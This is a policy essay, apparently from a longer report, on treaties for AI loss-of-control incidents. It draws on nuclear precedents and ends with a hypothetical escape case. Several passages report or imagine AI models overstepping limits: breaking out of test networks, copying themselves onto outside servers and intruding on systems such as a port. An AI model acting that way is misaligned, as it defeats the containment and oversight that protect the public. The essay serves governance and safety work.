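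Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. If an accident releases or may release radioactive material that could affect safety in another country, the government responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then keep them updated. This duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and transport, but notification is voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons. A companion treaty covers emergency help.

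The convention doesn't punish a government for having an accident, which removes one reason to hide it, but it doesn't punish silence either. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The convention leaves each government to judge whether its own accident matters abroad, and the levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report anything.

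Radiation crosses borders whether or not anyone reports it, and in 1986 and 2017 other countries detected it with their own instruments. A break-in by an AI system may leave no comparable trace, so a duty to warn would be more valuable for AI than it was for reactors, but compliance would be harder to check.

Governments had known about the danger of reactor accidents for decades before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 made silence about them look indefensible. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, considers how a crisis could bring about global coordination on AI and recommends preparing for one. It would be better to have the text of an agreement ready beforehand, because after an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, governments might not have the five months of calm they had in 1986 to write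 it.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have the most influence but have promised the least. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither government wants to hand that decision to AI. It resembles the game at 0.3, where each side would hold back even without an agreement.

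In September 2026, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments created a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. An AI agent wandering through a statistics portal would not necessarily have met that definition. The Chinese State Council's announcement is nearly identical to the American one, except that it uses "AI" where the White House writes "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

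CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups. However, a channel does not guarantee that anyone will answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Beijing had also suspended several military talks the previous summer over a dispute about Taiwan. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies mostly kept up their annual meetings through worse crises.

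Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" is weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the time.

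The American government has also limited how far such talks may go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November Trump again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This need not prevent a safety agreement, since two governments that disliked each other ran the Cold War agreements without creating a global authority.

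Other governments have promised more, although they have less control over frontier AI. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI systems reach agreed levels of ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent.

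Most of the signatories are not players in the game. They would suffer from an accident and gain little from a race, so they would prefer restraint at almost any *p*. Their signatures are good evidence that the fear is widely shared, but these signatories cannot hold back from a race they have not joined. Some have other kinds of influence. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

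A week later, American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of commitments that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". The accord is not an agreement between states, but the companies are rivals too, and it is easier for each of them to be careful if its competitors are also careful.

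On 9 November, nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names loss of control as a risk that common evaluations should address. Policy makers also recognize that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when it crosses borders.

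Two of the clauses matter most for escapes. In one, developers promise to build in ways of shutting down models, even during training and internal use, but only for operations "within their control". That would have been useful in several of the 2026 incidents once someone noticed them, but it would not cover a copy running on someone else's server, which is where the worst kind of loss of control begins. In the other, the signatories recognize the value of sharing timely information about "AI control incidents" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. This is very weak compared with the duty to notify "forthwith" that governments accepted after Chernobyl. CeSIA, the French group that helps run the red lines campaign, thinks the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

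Britain wants to go further when it presides over the G20 in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. The British AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami.

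In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House thinks Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. The G20 includes both countries, so it is a better place to try than Paris was, but Burnham will have to persuade an American government that has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. The second guardrail, a duty to report an escape, would be the easiest to turn into something like the 1986 convention because it would leave each country free to decide how to regulate its companies.

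### Who believes the warnings

A mutual safety agreement depends on governments seeing the danger in roughly the same way, and they may not. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

He has a point. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" and called for measures to restrict China's progress. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported criticism of the proposals in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Even without such coverage, if the people who say that AI may escape control also say that China must not be the one to build it, a Chinese official may reasonably wonder whether the danger is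 a reason for everyone to slow down or only for his own country to. Soviet admirals had no such doubt about the danger of collisions, because they had seen the damage to their own ships.

Specialists disagree widely as well. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. A writer in UnHerd (2026) cites a claim that the heads of AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10% to 25%, but doubts that estimate because humanity has survived earlier catastrophes. These estimates cover the whole world rather than one country's project, so they can't be used directly as values of *p* in the game, but they do show that informed people might place *p* in different regimes.

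Better measurement would help, but nobody can provide it yet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports on a letter that Burnham asked the AI Security Institute to publish. In it, the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. When the evidence is this uncertain, a government that wants to race can choose an estimate that justifies racing.

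The more countries compete, the more likely it is that one country's mistake will start a race. Suppose the true figure is 0.2, and each of five countries has a one in five chance of believing it is below 0.125. There is then a 67% chance that at least one of them will race even if it expects the others to hold back, and the rest may follow.

### The prize for winning

In the game, racing alone is worth 1.5 times as much as mutual restraint. Many people expect the real prize to be far larger. If it were 20, and two racers could expect 10 each, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did until *p* reached 0.5. There would be no range of *p* in which each country held back only because the other did, so there would be no stag hunt for a mutual safety agreement to solve.

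But the size of the prize matters only relative to the size of the disaster. If an accident meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, a country with a prize of 20 would race against a restrained rival only if *p* was below about 0.13. A government that expected loss of control to end its country would not race for any prize if the risk was substantial. Governments that talk about winning evidently don't expect that. On 3 December, less than a month after the Paris declaration, eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

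Fear of losing can drive a race as strongly as hope of winning. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to take over the work he has spent years mastering. Liu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build it anyway, and concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He is writing about companies and careers, but a government could reason the same way. In the basic game, a country that holds back while its rival succeeds gets 0. If it expected the winner to dominate it and counted that as −5, it would join a race already under way at any *p* up to about 0.62, compared with 0.23 in the basic game.

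The United States could reduce this fear by convincing other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how it might do so. (They use "restraint" to mean not threatening rivals, whereas in the game it means not racing.) They find two main difficulties. A promise that suits the United States now may not suit it once AI has made it much stronger, and the people who made the promise may have left office or changed their minds. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

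Patell and Guest's first difficulty also undermines the hopeful calculation about repeated rounds. Countries usually keep agreements with rivals partly because they will meet those rivals again. Soviet and American captains, for example, could expect to meet again the next month. A country that believed one victory would give it lasting dominance would have no later rounds to worry about. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. They argue that if rivals are also unsure, partial reassurance may be enough to keep the peace.

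### When safety makes racing more attractive

Sharing safety knowledge can also backfire. Suppose researchers publish a way to cut each racing country's risk of an accident from 0.2 to 0.05. This helps two countries that are already racing. But if two countries have been holding back because each trusts the other to do the same, the discovery turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Both now have a reason to race. If they do, each gets a payoff of 1.7 instead of 4, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to almost 10%.

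Some safety research speeds up AI more directly. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training language models on people's judgments of their answers, to get AI to do what people want. The technique also turned clumsy text generators into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. A rival that received a better method of this kind would get a system that was both more controllable and more valuable.

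The United States also had to decide how much to share about nuclear locks. McNaughton disclosed the idea in his speech, but not the engineering. When Chinese scientists reportedly asked for help with the locks in the 1990s, the United States refused, because a detailed description of a lock can reveal much about the weapon it secures.

There is little sign that locks or hotlines led either superpower to build more weapons during the Cold War, perhaps because fear of accidents had never restrained them. Such fear may not be restraining AI development today either. While countries are already racing, the risk that shared safety knowledge will tempt them to start is mostly theoretical, and sharing it can still reduce accidents. That risk would become more serious if governments agreed to stop. Even now, governments can start by sharing methods that make an escape less likely without making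 the model more capable, such as a way to check that a test network has no route to the internet.

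## What could states promise, and what should follow a crossing?

States could promise to license the companies that build advanced AI, test and contain their systems, forbid some training before it starts, and, if a system escapes, warn other states and open their own records. They cannot credibly promise that no system will ever escape. After an escape, other states should respond mildly to a government that took care and reported quickly, more firmly to one that was careless, and most severely to one that hid what had happened. They could usually do this without proving what the government intended.

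### One rule, rewritten four ways

A government that signed a rule against AI systems copying themselves without explicit human approval would be promising how systems will behave when it mostly does not run them. Negotiators could turn the rule into a promise by a state in at least four ways.

| What the state promises | Who decides whether it keeps the promise | What counts as a breach | What an honest accident means |
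|---|---|---|---|
| A result: no AI system will copy itself out of our territory without approval | Nobody entirely | Any unapproved copy | A breach, however careful the government was |
| Conduct: we will license developers, test their models and contain them | The government and its regulators | Poor oversight, even if nothing escapes | No breach if the oversight was good |
| An earlier limit: nobody here will train or deploy a model above a set threshold without proof that it is safe | The developer that starts the work and the government that permits it | Starting without permission | A breach only if the accident was crossing the threshold itself |
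| Duties afterwards: we will notify other states, help stop the system and open the records | The government, once it knows | Silence, delay or refusal | No breach, but the deadlines start to run |

Any version that keeps the words "explicit human approval" will be hard to verify. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a session of 76 experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. Discussing military AI, they warned that outsiders can hardly tell whether a human overseer is reviewing a machine's proposals or just rubber-stamping them. A company could also write the approval after a model escapes and present the escape as an authorized copy. A treaty would therefore have to specify who may approve a copy and require the approval to be recorded before the copy is made. The experts proposed tamper-proof records of a model's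 abilities and limits, made before its release, and the same technique could work for approvals.

### Promising a result

Governments have promised results before. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests only if they did not cause radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible, as FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* explains. On 18 December 1970, an American test called Baneberry opened a 315-foot crack in the Nevada desert. Radioactive material leaked out, exposing 86 workers to radiation, and Canadian authorities detected particles that had drifted over the border, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Soviet tests leaked too. American officials considered some of these leaks "technical violations", but the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicize them.

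A promise about results is easy to judge. Canada could tell whether the United States had kept its promise without knowing how well American engineers had sealed the shaft. But if the most powerful parties all expect to break a promise by accident, each has a reason to overlook the others' breaches. The United States and China both have leading AI developers, and they might overlook each other's escaped systems in the same way, which would leave other countries without a warning.

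The best answer to the objection that such promises punish bad luck is to separate compensation from punishment. A government that had taken good care would pay to repair the damage, as it would if its satellite fell on someone, but would face no sanctions. This may seem unfair to the government, but otherwise the victims bear the loss, and they had no say in whether the test went ahead. This answer works less well when the damage is too large for any government to repair.

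### Promising good conduct

A promise about conduct can be specific. Participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them and to large financial or cloud computing services. They also suggested banning models that continuously update their own weights. A developer can obey all of these rules, but the participants conceded that a capable model might get around them by finding a hidden way in or by persuading a person to act for it.

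*From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states carry out their due diligence partly by regulating cloud companies. These companies might have to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and sometimes suspend access, with stricter duties where the danger and the company's control are greater. This would suit countries that have data centers but no leading AI developer, because an escaped model needs computers to run on.

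Most such countries would have few enforceable rules to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions dealt with what people do with AI nearly four times as often as with what a system can do. The study leaves out the United States and China, where promises about conduct would matter most.

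Critics can fairly object that conduct rules reward paperwork. A reviewer who read only the instructions for Anthropic's hacking tests would have believed the machines were offline, but an inspector who tried to open an outside website from one would probably have found the connection within minutes. A treaty should therefore require practical checks like this, preferably unannounced, as well as written descriptions of the precautions.

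The Athens participants discussed licensing private organizations to check whether developers meet safety levels that governments would set. A developer that failed could lose its license to operate. Licensing them might provide enough inspectors, but regulators should assign the inspectors, because developers that chose their own would have a reason to choose lenient ones. Even good inspectors would miss a flaw that nobody knew about, like the one that let OpenAI's models out in July.

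### Forbidding an earlier step

The most detailed published design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI that would stop dangerous systems from being built. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit.

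Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented the agreement at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They chose to limit training because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. The operations in a training run can be counted in advance, so a government can tell whether it is keeping the promise. A run could still exceed the limit by accident, for example if a company miscounts. Under the draft, a government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it.

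The draft's definitions are stricter. Any unauthorized development above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, which avoids arguments about the company's intent. Read literally, the presumption also covers a company that exceeded them by miscounting. The draft allows "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against projects with that aim. These must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, so a military strike over a miscount would violate the draft. Still, dropping the presumption whenever a government finds, stops and reports the run itself would be safer.

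A fixed limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in 2025, could perform that many in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits for 30 days with immediate effect.

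The agreement would also leave existing models uncontained, because it would let people keep using them. If it took effect now, these would include the models that broke into outside systems in 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a dangerous model, rules have to cover its use as well as further training. States that accepted the agreement's limits would still need to promise containment.

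The version in the table would allow training above the threshold with proof of safety. For now it would work as a ban, because there is no accepted way to prove that an advanced model is safe. Governments could instead base the threshold on what a model can do, as some companies do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised that if AI became able to improve itself, the company would halt development until adequate safeguards were specified. One of the framework's two signs of this ability was a generation of progress in about four weeks, sustained for several months. A company could get through three generations before that sign was clear.

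The Athens participants wanted regulators to hold companies to commitments like this one. They expected trouble with any threshold for self-improvement, because AI already helps build AI and any line would look arbitrary. They also expected governments to claim exemptions for national security.

The two groups disagree about how to begin. The Athens participants preferred public purchasing, rules for particular industries and model laws, because they expected governments to avoid binding limits. That approach could produce good conduct rules country by country, but not a halt, because a government has little reason to halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist and propose building up to the agreement in stages.

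### Duties after the event

Duties that begin after an escape are the easiest for a government to keep, because by then it knows something has happened. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes a proposal for agreements under which national safety authorities would commit to report incidents, set tripwires (warning signs that trigger an agreed action) and make contingency plans.

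Some national rules already require reports. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified on that ground. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two systems, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A treaty should cover near misses and these groups of small incidents, since several small escapes from one laboratory may be the best warning of a large one.

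Besides sending experts, the government responsible could help stop the system by supplying a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that cloud companies in other countries could search for copies and delete them. Opening the records means preserving the logs at once and letting foreign inspectors read them. The MIRI draft offers a useful compromise for its training inspections, letting inspectors examine code and data but not take any away.

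Chatham House wants governments to draft such texts before a crisis but leave difficult questions, including enforcement, until later. That would make a text easier to agree on. But if states also put off deciding how to respond to an escape, the victim and the suspect would have to negotiate a response during a crisis.

### Telling an accident from a pretext

After an escape, states could mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, or an accident for an attack. Trying harder to establish intent would not necessarily help. Suppose that five of every 100 escapes are deliberate and the rest are accidents. Investigators recognize 80% of the deliberate escapes, but wrongly call 10% of the accidents deliberate. They would accuse governments in 13 or 14 of every 100 cases, and about 70% of those governments would be innocent.

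The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody could predict the size of an explosion exactly. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, a memorandum by President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, the two sides therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about a breach, and the United States would review each one to check that it was not part of a wider attempt to evade the limit.

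The understanding did not specify how large a "slight" breach could be, and Scowcroft told the American negotiator not to commit to a figure. He also confirmed that the United States would test weapons designed for yields up to the limit. If errors in both directions are equally likely, a weapon designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed that yield about half the time. Fred Iklé, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had objected that the understanding was "too loose" and could make compliance hard to monitor (Iklé, in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*).

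He proved largely right. Edward Ifft, one of the American negotiators, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that newspaper columnists, using leaked information, soon accused Moscow of cheating. Scientists could not refute the charge, because the seismic data fitted estimates both above and below the limit. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded it, by accident or on purpose. Poor measurement caused much of the damage, because for 16 years both sides observed the limit without exchanging the data that was supposed to make it verifiable.

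An allowance for AI accidents would need clearer terms. States might excuse one escape a year if the government responsible reported it within a day and helped remove every copy within a week. A second escape in the same year would bring an inspection, but should not by itself bring an accusation. If careful governments each have one accidental escape every five years on average, each has a just under 2% chance of having two or more in a given year. Among ten such governments, that would happen about once every six years.

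The companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals, made it unnecessary to judge intent. Each side declared its weapons test sites. Ifft explains that any explosion inside those sites counted as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful, whatever its purpose. An AI treaty could similarly list the laboratories where researchers may test whether models copy themselves. A copy that stayed inside a listed laboratory would count as a test, and any other unapproved copy would count as a crossing.

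Governments also need to talk quickly so that an accident isn't mistaken for an attack. Under the MIRI draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an explanation. Even 36 hours is too long while a system is spreading, because Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 outside systems within about an hour.

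### Grading the response

A graded response would depend mainly on two things that inspectors can check: how good the oversight was, and when the government reported.

| What investigators find | What follows |
|---|---|
| Good oversight and a prompt report | The state repairs the damage and publishes the causes, and others help |
| Poor oversight and a prompt report | The same, plus foreign inspections and a halt to similar tests until the fault is gone |
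| The government hid the escape | All of the above, plus trade penalties or the loss of access to advanced chips |
| The government withheld or destroyed the records | The same as for hiding the escape |
| Clear evidence of a deliberate release | The ordinary response to a hostile act by a state |

The penalty for hiding an escape must be much heavier than the penalty for admitted carelessness, because a government that hides an escape may never get caught. States could use access to markets as leverage, as both the Beijing statement and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggest.

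Treating missing records as concealment could be harsh on a government if a company in its country had deleted them. Governments could guard against this by requiring developers to store copies of their logs with someone else.

The MIRI draft has its own series of responses: more monitoring, giving up AI hardware, sanctions and finally protective actions. It has no rule that a government that admits an accident should be treated better than one that hides it. Protective actions must end once the threat is gone. That is a sensible rule for stopping a dangerous project, but it does not settle what the government responsible owes afterwards.

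The draft's decision procedure is also weak. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it was in violation or a short-notice inspection on its territory. Each could still gather intelligence on the other and take protective actions on credible evidence, so a dispute between them could go straight from an unsatisfactory explanation to sabotage. It would be better if a late report or a missing log automatically triggered an inspection.

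### An escape from discovery to settlement

Suppose two countries, Norvia and Tarland, have signed a treaty with these rules. On Monday, a licensed company in Norvia is testing how well a model can hack. The model finds a route to the internet and copies itself onto rented servers in a third country, Ostra. An engineer notices strange traffic on Tuesday, but her manager wants to understand it before telling anyone.

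On Thursday, the computers at Tarland's main port stop working. Investigators trace the intruder to the servers in Ostra and find that the account was opened from Norvia. The two governments are in the middle of a fishing dispute, and some of Tarland's ministers want to retaliate that night. If they did, they would be attacking a government that does not yet know about the escape.

Tarland uses the treaty's emergency channel instead. Norvia answers within two hours and orders all its licensed developers to check their systems. The company admits the escape on Friday morning. Norvia sends out the model's fingerprint. By the following Wednesday, cloud companies have found and deleted 11 copies in three countries, and the port has lost $40 million.

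Inspectors from Tarland and a neutral country then read the logs and find that nobody told the model to leave the test network. Norvia's rules required an outside expert to check the network for routes to the internet. The expert signed the form without trying to connect, and the regulator had not reviewed the expert's work for a year. The company kept quiet for three days, but the government reported the incident within hours of finding out.

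The inspectors therefore conclude that Norvia's oversight was poor but that its government hid nothing. Four months later, Norvia pays the $40 million and recovers part of it from the company. It suspends the company's license and accepts unannounced foreign inspections for two years. Tarland imposes no sanctions. If the expert and the regulator had done their jobs, Norvia would have owed only the $40 million. If a Norvian minister had known on Tuesday and said nothing, the country would also have temporarily lost access to imported AI chips.

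The copies had read the port's customs files, and Tarland still cannot rule out that Norvia's intelligence service arranged the escape. Under these rules, though, to pass off an attack as an accident, Norvia would have had to pay $40 million, lose the use of a laboratory and accept foreign inspectors for two years. No sensible government would do that for customs files. It might do it for the plans of a missile defense system, and Tarland would have to protect those in the usual way, by keeping them off any network an intruder could reach.
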